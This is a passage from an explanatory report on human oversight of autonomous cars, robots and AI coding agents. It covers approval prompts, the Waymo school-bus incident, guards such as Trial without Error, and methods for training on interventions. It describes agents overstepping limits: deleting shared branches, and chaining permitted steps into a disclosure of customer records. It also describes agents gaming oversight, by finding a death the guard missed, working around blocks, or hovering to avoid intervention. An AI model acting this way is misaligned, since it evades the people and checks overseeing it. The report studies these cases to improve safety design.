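A plan still has to specify the steps that matter. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Approving a plan to "clean up old branches" wouldn't have settled which copies to delete. A useful plan would have listed the branches and their locations, and the agent would have asked separately about any deletion the user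 couldn't reverse.

People can also make some decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day of work. This replaces repeated decisions with a few that people make before they are busy, but it works only if the categories fit what later happens.

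*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated ten-task sessions in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The simulation assumed a rate for this fatigue, and the approval policies ranked differently when that rate changed, so designers can't use it to determine how many prompts are too many.

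Each remaining prompt should show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information about the action's effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine command, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. A better prompt would list the files the script will change and show whether the user can restore them.

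The effect of one action can also depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a spreadsheet, shares a folder with a contractor and then moves the spreadsheet into that folder. The user might reasonably permit any of these steps alone, but together they disclose the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a prompt that links the agent's earlier steps to their combined consequence. A chronological list of the same steps would contain the necessary facts but leave the user to connect them.

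### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside met a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

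The Waymo car, travelling towards the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, this time from the Waymo car's direction, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

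The car had correctly stopped and broke the law only after it received help, so asking led to a worse result than staying stopped would have. Human error was plainly part of the sequence, but School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far because the NTSB's report leaves the probable cause open.

In March, the agency added another incident in Austin to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so early 2027 at the soonest. The agent's error can't account for every such incident. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the US road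 safety regulator began examining whether Waymo's earlier software fix was adequate.

### Why the car followed the answer

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car doesn't rely solely on the agent and keeps using other information after a reply arrives. All seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey's questions assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances, and asks why the car complied.

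The NTSB hasn't answered that question, but the kind of advice may matter. If an agent suggests a path through a parked van, the car's sensors can show that the path is blocked. An answer to a factual question is harder to reject, because the car requests help only when its own data leaves the fact uncertain. If the software treats the reply as final, it ignores the car's own evidence, and even if it weighs the two together, it can still favor a trusted agent's reply over what the cameras show.

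Suppose agents are right 98 percent of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. A "No" then multiplies the odds that the signals are active by 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. The table shows how the car's estimate should change after one "No", and after a second "No" from an agent whose errors are unrelated to the first agent's. These figures are assumed because neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the real ones.

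| Car's first estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 66.9% | 4.0% |

If passing a bus with active signals is 500 times as bad as waiting for it to leave, the car should move only when it estimates less than a 0.2 percent chance that the signals are active. In these examples, one "No" never lowers the estimate that far, even for the car that began with the most doubt. A car that followed whichever answer was more likely would drive on in the first two cases. That would be a bad decision even if the car weighed the evidence correctly, because it ignores the difference in stakes.

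The agent's mistake also has no public explanation. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which seems too short to explain the mistake, although an individual connection can be slower. The office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, but its criticism of foreign licences concerns Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. The agent may have inferred from the passing traffic that the bus wasn't loading, or may have looked when the flashing lights were dark. Neither would explain missing the stop arms if they were visible in the video.

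The incident also blurs the line between advising a car and driving it. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. Waymo responds that the car remains in control at all times. Both descriptions can fit the Austin incident, in which the car operated its own pedals but moved after an agent's one-word reply.

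### Wording the question

The car asked about two facts in one question, so "no" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the agent had answered the two parts separately, the software could have compared each answer with what the cameras showed. A reply of "not a school bus" about a vehicle that the car had confidently identified as one would have been a reason to ask again.

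The question also let the car move if the agent answered "No", which an agent might do because they hadn't noticed the signals. A safer request would make the agent report what they saw before the car could continue. For example, the request could be "What position are the stop arms in?", with the options "extended", "folded" and "can't tell". The car could go only if the agent chose "folded" and gave a similar answer about the lights. An agent could still choose the wrong option, but one who only glanced at the scene would be less likely to give the answer that releases the car.

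A system can also offer several options instead of presenting one plan for approval. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes a robotaxi that generates several solutions and asks a remote agent for guidance. This helps when the difficulty is choosing between paths, but all the options may be wrong. The kitchen robot described earlier included "an option not listed here" for such cases. If the car marks one option as preferred, the agent may also approve it out of habit, just as programmers approve commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* avoided this influence by describing each action without recommending approval.

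Some answers are too vague or incomplete to use directly. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, trained a language model to ask an expert follow-up questions before writing a new plan. They tested it in the video game Minecraft, where an agent's plan might include getting stone but not digging down to find it. The model was trained on general question-answering tasks, so it hadn't simply memorised facts about the game. The complete system raised success rates by 32 percent on normal tasks and nearly 70 percent on hard ones. The expert's knowledge contributed to those gains, so they don't show how much the follow-up questions helped.

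### Second opinions

A second answer is most useful when the agent giving it is unlikely to repeat the first agent's mistake. In the table for the school bus, two independent replies reduced a 70 percent estimate to 0.1 percent. The reduction could be much smaller if the second agent saw the same misleading image or knew the first agent's answer. The second agent should answer without seeing the first reply, preferably after watching a longer stretch of video.

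Evidence from another source may be better still. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used online tracking software to avoid school buses. Location data from that software could also help check an agent's answer, because neither a camera fault nor the agent's inattention would affect that data. It would show that a school bus was there, but not whether its stop arms were out.

Anthropic's experiment shows why adding a second reviewer may achieve little. Two testers who each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands would together catch about 25 percent if their errors were independent, still far below auto mode's 89 percent. They would probably catch fewer, because both would read the same uninformative prompt. Improving the prompt may therefore help more than adding a second reviewer.

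Second answers also take time from the shared pool of supervisors. A company can limit this by requesting one only when the stakes are high and the first answer would let the system leave a safe state, or when the answer conflicts with the system's own evidence. In Austin, the car was already stationary, so waiting for another reply would have done little harm.

### Time to understand the situation

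A Waymo agent starts each request without having seen what led up to it, but can view live video, rewind it, and look at a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the request concerns a school bus, a clip that began before the car stopped might show the bus's arms swinging out. It would also cover several flashes of the lights, which an agent who glanced only briefly could miss. A company that judges agents mainly by how fast they reply discourages them from watching such a clip.

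Programmers face a similar problem when an agent has worked alone for hours. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Auto mode makes long runs easier, so the few remaining requests may reach someone who has lost track of the work. In each request, the agent should explain what it has changed since the user last looked, why it has stopped and what it would do after each possible answer.

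The situation can also change while the person is thinking. If a person confirms that a bus's stop arms are folded and they then swing out, the answer no longer applies. The software can store each answer with the scene the person saw and discard the answer if an important detail changes. It can likewise discard a programmer's permission to delete a file if someone else has since edited that file.

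A careful answer takes time that a moving vehicle may not have. At 35 miles per hour, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car travels about 156 metres in ten seconds. Unless the car can slow down or stop safely by itself, the agent has to answer before they can look properly.

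## Making the situation safe

A system that needs help must be able to wait for it safely. The supervisor may then have to take control, get the system out of trouble and hand control back, and each of these steps can create a new danger.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A delivery robot can usually wait where it is. A car that cannot continue performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should bring it to a stop in a minimal risk condition.

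The "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" means only that the other options were worse. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) explains that a car that stops on a motorway's hard shoulder is usually in the least dangerous place available, while one that stops in a traffic lane has fast vehicles coming up behind it. Both can be minimal risk conditions. Stopping in a lane is less dangerous in town, because speeds are lower and drivers expect stationary cars. A safe stop can also become unsafe as the traffic changes, and a car that is safe itself can endanger others, as Waymo's cars did when they blocked emergency vehicles during the San Francisco blackout.

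The car has to check its surroundings before it chooses where to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and judged braking in a straight line unsafe under their assumptions. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should stay off roads where it can drive but could not stop at an acceptable risk.

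Regulators may never learn that a driverless car stopped in a dangerous place. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) show that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on manufacturers' safety arguments and reports from vehicles in use. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal the engineering standards body made in April, when the rules were still a draft, notes that the text did not require a report when a car stopped successfully in an unsafe place. A count of failed stops would therefore leave out a car that completed its stop in a motorway lane.

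### How long a car waits for its driver

Some cars drive themselves on certain roads, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when asked. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that do this at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

When such a system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand", which is a visual warning with a sound or vibration. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. Until then it must keep driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if something such as an obstacle forces it to. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

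During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It must stop in the place that reduces the risk most, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds the driver has to respond, and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². It must therefore be able to drive itself for at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after asking for help. If the problem is known in advance, such as the exit where its route leaves the motorway, the car must ask early enough to stop before reaching it. If the problem is unexpected, the rule can only require the car to ask as soon as it detects the problem, so whether the driver gets the full 10 seconds depends on the range of the car's sensors.

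### Pausing, copying and undoing

Pausing is a software agent's nearest equivalent to stopping the car, and an agent can also pause in a bad place. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. If it closes the old one and then stops to ask a question, the shop can't take orders until somebody replies. The agent should ask before closing the old database, or reopen it before pausing.

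An agent can also work in a copy of the files or database, which a person checks before it replaces the original. The person can take as long as they need, because nothing live depends on the unfinished work. But actions in the copy can still affect systems outside it. If the copy contains an online shop's real payment credentials, for example, a test order can charge a customer's card. And if other people change the original in the meantime, replacing it with the agent's version would erase their changes.

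Undoing an agent's changes requires a backup made before the agent acted and stored where the agent can't delete it. An agent with permission to wipe a server can also wipe any backups stored on it. Restoring a backup brings back a deleted file, but it doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment, so the agent still has to ask before sending either.

### Taking control

A person who takes over abruptly may start steering before they understand the situation. Under Regulation No. 157, a driver who responds to a demand to take over by holding the wheel gets control only if the car confirms that they are attentive, for example by checking that their eyes are on the road. The driver can also take over by steering, braking or using the off switch, but the system has to guard against accidental touches. After the handover, the car may reduce its steering support gradually so that the driver does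 not feel the full change at once.

A remote operator has a harder job. Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator may have to switch from doing almost nothing to handling a demanding task, with incomplete data and perhaps several vehicles to look after. They expect mistakes to be likely at first and rarer with experience, but they base this on the working conditions, not on a measured error rate.

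The transfer can also fail halfway. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks it can't handle, so a remote operator starts guiding it through. If the connection fails while the car is still in the roadworks, the operator can no longer control it, and its own software is outside the conditions it was designed for. The car could hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

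Motional and Nuro told Senator Markey in letters that their cars would reach a safe state on their own if they lost the connection. That is hardest to guarantee where a car has just asked for help. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose permitting remote operation only where a separate onboard system, built solely to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, can still do so.

### Moving to a safer place

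Once in control, the operator has to decide whether to move the vehicle at all. Kröger and Brettin list several ways moving a car out of a motorway lane could make things worse. The connection could drop partway, a faulty car could swerve into a faster lane, or the move could confuse drivers who expected the car to stay put.

Whether to move a stopped car depends partly on how long help will take to arrive. Suppose the car has a 0.01 percent chance of being hit each minute in a lane and a 0.001 percent chance on the shoulder, and moving it there carries a one-off risk of 0.1 percent. If a recovery crew is 30 minutes away, the total risk is about 0.3 percent for staying and 0.13 percent for moving, so the operator should move the car. If the crew is 5 minutes away, the risks are about 0.05 and 0.105 percent, so the operator should leave it in the lane. A company might find both options unacceptable,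 and Kröger and Brettin warn that operators will sometimes face such a choice.

Companies limit the danger by keeping these moves slow. Tesla told the senator that its operators may drive a car directly only as a last resort. It said the software first checks the connection and the car's condition, and the car then starts from a standstill and never exceeds 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph. As of February 2026, staff had never used the tool outside training.

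### Handing control back

A stationary car may be safe but still unfit to continue. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules let a fully automated car leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. A 2024 international standard always requires a person to be involved. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to switch itself off after the manoeuvre, and the driver can turn it back on only after restarting the engine.

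The rules give much less guidance on what to do when the cause remains, or when the car has lost only part of its equipment, such as a backup power supply. They also differ between countries. In Germany, a remote operator can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another. In Switzerland, if the car can't move off by itself, somebody has to go and drive it away.

Even if nothing is broken, the supervisor may return control in a state that the policy was not trained on. Suppose an operator frees a delivery robot from a gap and leaves it at an angle, a few centimetres from the wall. If the robot trained only on runs that began in the middle of a corridor, this starting position is a distribution shift, and it may immediately drive into the wall. It may also still be following its old plan, which leads back into the gap.

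A better handback starts with the robot in a position it has handled before. The robot then works out its location again, discards the old plan and takes control only if its novelty and risk scores are low. ThriftyDAgger did part of this by setting stricter conditions for the robot to take control back than to give it up. Software agents need a similar check. A user who took over may have edited files the agent read earlier, so the agent has to reread them before it continues.

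### Trial without Error

A supervisor can't keep stepping in if the same danger recurs every few seconds. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a trained model could take over. The agents learned Atari games by trial and error, and the researchers counted certain outcomes as catastrophic.

For the first 4.5 hours, one of two researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the guard, then learned from these recorded decisions to predict which actions the researcher would block. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe in their data, which also caused some false alarms. The guard then replaced the researcher for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

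| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | About 1 death per 10,000 frames |

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died about once every 200 frames, so the guard made deaths 50 times rarer but did not eliminate them.

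An earlier version of the Road Runner guard had failed more badly. The agent could replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second, by dying at the right moment. The guard blocked the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. That position did not resemble the guard's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the guard, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

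The agent could avoid all the chosen catastrophes at the last moment. In Pong, it only had to move the paddle up. A guard that acts so late would be of little use for a car that is already going too fast on ice.

### The agent behind the guard

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that a person blocked from causing catastrophes only at first. After that, nothing blocked the agents, but they received a large penalty for each catastrophe. They learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing some.

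In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training makes a neural network lose something it had learned. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen stops receiving penalties for going there. As it continues training on other parts of the game, it eventually tries the forbidden area again.

The guarded agents had the same weakness. Saunders and colleagues kept the guard on but counted the catastrophes a trained agent attempted, which indicates how many it would have caused without the guard. They also tried stopping the agent's learning and making it always choose its most probable action, instead of picking at random according to the probabilities.

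| Agent in Pong, with the guard on | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, random choice | 0.012 |
| Still learning, most probable action | 0.079 |
| Learning stopped, random choice | 0.003 |
| Learning stopped, most probable action | 0 |

The ordinary agent, in the first row, attempted about one catastrophe every 83 games, and the guard blocked them all. The penalties had made attempts much rarer, since early in training the agent had attempted one roughly every 166 frames. But even after it had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so it could have looked either safe or dangerous in a short test.

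The guard worked even when the policy was harmful. The researchers applied it to an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area, and the guard still blocked every attempt while the agent learned to play well. A record of zero catastrophes therefore shows only that the policy and guard are safe together. To learn how safe the policy is on its own, a designer has to count how often the guard steps in.

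The cost of training a guard depends on how often the agent gets into trouble. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of watching, at 0.8 seconds per frame and 166 frames per attempt. If the agent already avoided the forbidden area, it would attempt a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same number of examples would take roughly 110 days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a dangerous ledge, the estimated time was a year or more. Training a guard therefore takes more human time when the agent's policy is safer, unless designers can produce dangerous examples on purpose, for instance in a simulator.

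### Guards and recovery policies since then

Blocking an action is useful only if the system has something safer to do instead. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related design in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a second policy trained on human demonstrations. The second policy's actions then become training data that can improve the first.

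Shielding, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and Recovery RL, which trains a separate policy to steer away from danger, remain central. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that predict the results of their actions before taking them, and includes both among its representative works for the stage at which such a system acts. The onboard stopping system that Brettin and colleagues propose would do a similar job for a remotely driven car, though they have demonstrated it only on a worked example.

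In their survey, Wang and colleagues also warn that when one model both chooses actions and judges them, the same error can affect both. Suppose a robot loses track of an obstacle that has passed out of view, so it predicts a clear path and drives ahead. A guard that relies on the same prediction will approve the movement. A guard with its own sensor, such as a bumper switch that cuts the motors, could still stop the robot.

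Claude Code's auto mode is a guard for a software agent. Blocking a command does not by itself retrain the model that proposed it, and a blocked agent may find another way to do its task that the guard fails to recognise, as in Road Runner. After repeated blocks, auto mode returns to manual approval, which limits how long the agent can search for a way around the guard before a person sees what it is doing.

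## Training the system on its interventions

A guard doesn't change the policy, so developers have to train the policy if they want it to improve. Interventions are good training data because they happen where the policy goes wrong.

### How small errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much it can cost when a policy that copies a person drifts into situations the person never reached. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and that in situations the person does reach, the policy chooses a different action from the person with probability ε. Over T steps, the policy's total cost can exceed the person's by up to

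T²ε

The square appears because one mistake can cause many more. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and its first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong. On a 100-step trip, the chance of a mistake is about 10 percent, and on average about 50 steps remain when it happens, so the robot gets about 5 steps wrong per trip. On a 200-step trip, a mistake is nearly twice as likely and leaves about twice as many steps, so the average rises to about 19. If the robot recovered from each mistake immediately, it would average 0.1 wrong steps on the shorter trip and 0.2 on the longer one.

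T²ε is a worst case, but some tasks do reach this rate of growth. More demonstrations can lower ε, but the limit still grows with the square of the task's length. If the task became twice as long, developers would have to cut the error rate to a quarter of its previous value to keep the same limit.

### DAgger

In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a person first demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a policy on the demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the person gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that performed best in validation.

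With enough rounds, the limit on the extra cost becomes roughly

uTε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the policies reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over straight afterwards. If a person could always get the delivery robot back on course at a cost of 3 steps, u would be 3. With ε still at 1 in 1,000, this part of the limit would be 0.3 for a 100-step trip and 0.6 for a 200-step trip, so doubling the length only doubles it.

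The improvement depends on u staying small. If a wrong action sends the robot down a staircase, even an expert can't complete the trip, so u can be as large as T and the limit again grows with the square of T. DAgger therefore offers little protection against irreversible states.

The policy must also be able to imitate the person in all the situations in the collection. If the person avoids a glass door because they know where it is, but the robot's camera can't detect it, ε will stay high however many answers the person gives. The guarantee also compares the policy with the person, so a policy that copies a poor driver perfectly will drive poorly.

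### Giving the person full control

DAgger is awkward for a human teacher. In its simplest form, the policy steers while a person says how they would steer, so they never feel the effect of their own choices. In another version, control switches at random between the person and the policy. *HG-DAgger* argues that this can feel like a delay in the controls. People may respond by overcorrecting, as pilots sometimes do when steadying an aircraft, and the policy then learns from the overcorrections.

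In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, a person watches the system and takes over when it enters a situation they consider unsafe. They keep full control until the system is safe, then hand back control. Only the actions they take during these recoveries are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger in simulation and on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. A safety driver sat in the car while a second driver, the expert, who could see the simulated obstacles, made corrections with a separate steering wheel and pedals. The first policy trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and each of five further rounds was meant to add 2,000. The expert supplied fewer in the last round because the policy was avoiding unsafe situations without help. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned from less data than DAgger or plain copying, trained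 more steadily and drove more like a person.

The takeovers also helped set a threshold for detecting danger. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the software recorded how much they disagreed each time the expert took over. It averaged the last quarter of these readings because they came from policies most like the final one. Kelly and colleagues proposed later using the threshold to decide when the policy should give up control.

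HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. ThriftyDAgger and AIM reduce the need for constant watching by letting the system choose when to hand over control.

### What one takeover can teach

Suppose a robot drives well for 60 seconds, then veers towards a trolley for 2 seconds before a supervisor takes over for 5 seconds to steer it clear. The supervisor's actions show how to steer away from the trolley. The takeover also suggests that the robot did something wrong in the previous 2 seconds. The supervisor didn't take over during the first 60 seconds, which suggests that the robot's driving was acceptable then.

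HG-DAgger trains the robot only on the supervisor's actions, so the robot may learn to swerve at the last moment without learning to avoid the trolley earlier. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver will learn to brake hard, but it would be better to avoid situations that require hard braking.

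Takeovers, and the lack of them, can also be misleading evidence of how well the system was acting. People take time to react, so the worst action may have come well before the takeover. A supervisor may step in because they are nervous, or let clumsy driving continue because it seems harmless. If nobody was watching, as is usual in a system-gated design, the lack of a takeover is no evidence of approval.

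Sirius, a 2022 framework for robots that learn while people supervise their work, gave extra weight in training to the person's corrections and less weight to the robot's actions just before a takeover, so that the policy would be less likely to copy the robot's mistakes.

HIL-SERL (2025) combined human corrections with reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), HIL-SERL updates the policy, the networks that estimate the value of its actions, and a classifier that recognises success. Because the reward comes from completing the task, the policy can improve on a person's correction instead of only copying it.

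### RECAP

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a similar combination to a large general-purpose robot model. In a post about the work, the company says that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the model and its training method, RECAP, in *π∗0.6*. They started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

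During practice, an expert watched some attempts and took control when necessary. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure. A second network, the value model, learned from these labels to estimate how many steps remained before the robot would succeed, with a large penalty for attempts that failed.

The software uses these estimates to judge the robot's actions:

advantage = (steps left now) − (steps left 50 steps later) − 50

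Suppose the value model estimates that making an espresso will take 300 more steps. If it estimates 230 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is 300 − 230 − 50 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first estimate. If it instead estimates 270, the advantage is −20, perhaps because the robot fumbled the cup.

The software then labels each action "positive" or "negative" based on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's latest practice data count as positive. The policy trains on every action and its label, and during later work the software gives the policy the label "positive". The bad actions therefore stay in the data as examples of "negative", and the policy doesn't learn to repeat them.

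RECAP always labels a person's corrections as positive, on the assumption that experts correct the robot well. It uses the value model to label everything else, including the robot's actions before a takeover, so a long stretch without an intervention doesn't automatically count as good.

The table compares each final policy with one that had learned from demonstrations of the task but hadn't yet practised it. Throughput is the number of successful tasks per hour.

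| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Boxes (two rounds) | 600 per round | 360 per round | Throughput doubled |
| T-shirts and shorts (two rounds) | 300 per round | None | Throughput rose 50% |

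Success rates exceeded 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. But box assembly became slower after the first round before improving in the second.

These results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because no task has a matched comparison with and without them. The T-shirt policy improved through practice alone. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The main text says it learned this without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

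Amin and colleagues say that corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. Corrections are less useful for improving speed or other subtle details, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts are inconsistent. Once the T-shirt policy was nearly as fast as the expert, the expert had trouble correcting it at all.

RECAP also needs people to label results and reset the scene between attempts. Each round starts from the original general model and trains on all the data collected so far, because the policy can drift if training continues from the latest version.

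### After RECAP

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced RL tokens, a more efficient way to improve delicate movements. The large model, which stays unchanged, produces a compact summary of what it has computed, and a small policy learns from that summary by reinforcement learning. After minutes or hours of practice, robots completed the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times as fast. Some became faster than a person controlling the robot remotely, which they couldn't have achieved just by copying such a person.

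RL tokens suit a difficult moment within a task, such as an insertion, whereas RECAP is meant to improve performance across a whole task. Physical Intelligence followed these methods in April with π0.7, a general model designed to handle a wider range of situations without being trained for each one.

Other groups have continued to train on interventions. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists two such methods from 2026, RAPolicy and CIDER. RAPolicy's developers count unassisted successes separately, so a supervisor's rescues don't inflate the policy's score.

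### Rewarding a policy for avoiding interventions

RECAP needs someone to say whether each attempt succeeded. Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, instead uses interventions as the reward signal. The policy receives −1 for the action just before an intervention and 0 for every other action. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to avoid actions that lead to an intervention, even if the intervention comes several steps later.

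The method is based on the idea that people can often recognise a mistake even if they can't correct it well. A passenger may know that a car is too close to the kerb without being a good driver. With RLIF, the policy can learn from the passenger's decision to intervene without copying their steering, so it can end up driving better than they do.

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. In the main version, the expert usually stepped in when a separate value function rated the robot's action as clearly worse than the expert's own. For comparison, they tried experts who stepped in at random. A score of 100 means the robot performed as well as a reference expert.

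| Task and the expert's own score | RLIF, informed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping, about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF learned to walk and hop from experts who could barely do either, when the interventions were well timed. This was possible because the value function could identify good actions even when the expert couldn't perform them. When Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate, RLIF's results got worse. RLIF can therefore learn from less skilled corrections than HG-DAgger needs, but it depends more on the supervisor knowing when to step in.

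The comparison also favours RLIF somewhat, because HG-DAgger's expert stepped in whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a set amount. With the best walking expert, HG-DAgger scored 54 under this rule and 113 when the same expert stepped in at random with a probability of 85 percent. Some of its low scores therefore come from the intervention rule and not from copying the corrections.

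A person supervised RLIF's two tests on a physical robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm to spare, succeeding every time after six rounds of training that took 20 minutes in total. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 percent of the time after seven rounds.

### The lander that never lands

A policy can avoid interventions and still fail at its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* demonstrates this with Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently. The simulated supervisor stops the lander only if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped either by descending slowly or by staying high above the ground, and RLIF learned to stay high.

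The paper explains the result by describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies together form a many-sided shape, and those with the fewest interventions lie on one face of it. If the supervisor steps in whenever the lander takes any action but the best one, that face is a single point, the best policy. If the supervisor steps in only before a crash, the face is large and includes both policies that land well and policies that hover endlessly.

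The interventions are informative if every policy on the face does the task about equally well. Otherwise, something else has to determine which policy the system learns. RLIF's learning algorithm adds a small bonus for varied actions, which doesn't reward the lander for landing. The paper also proves that no fixed rule for choosing among these policies is best for every task.

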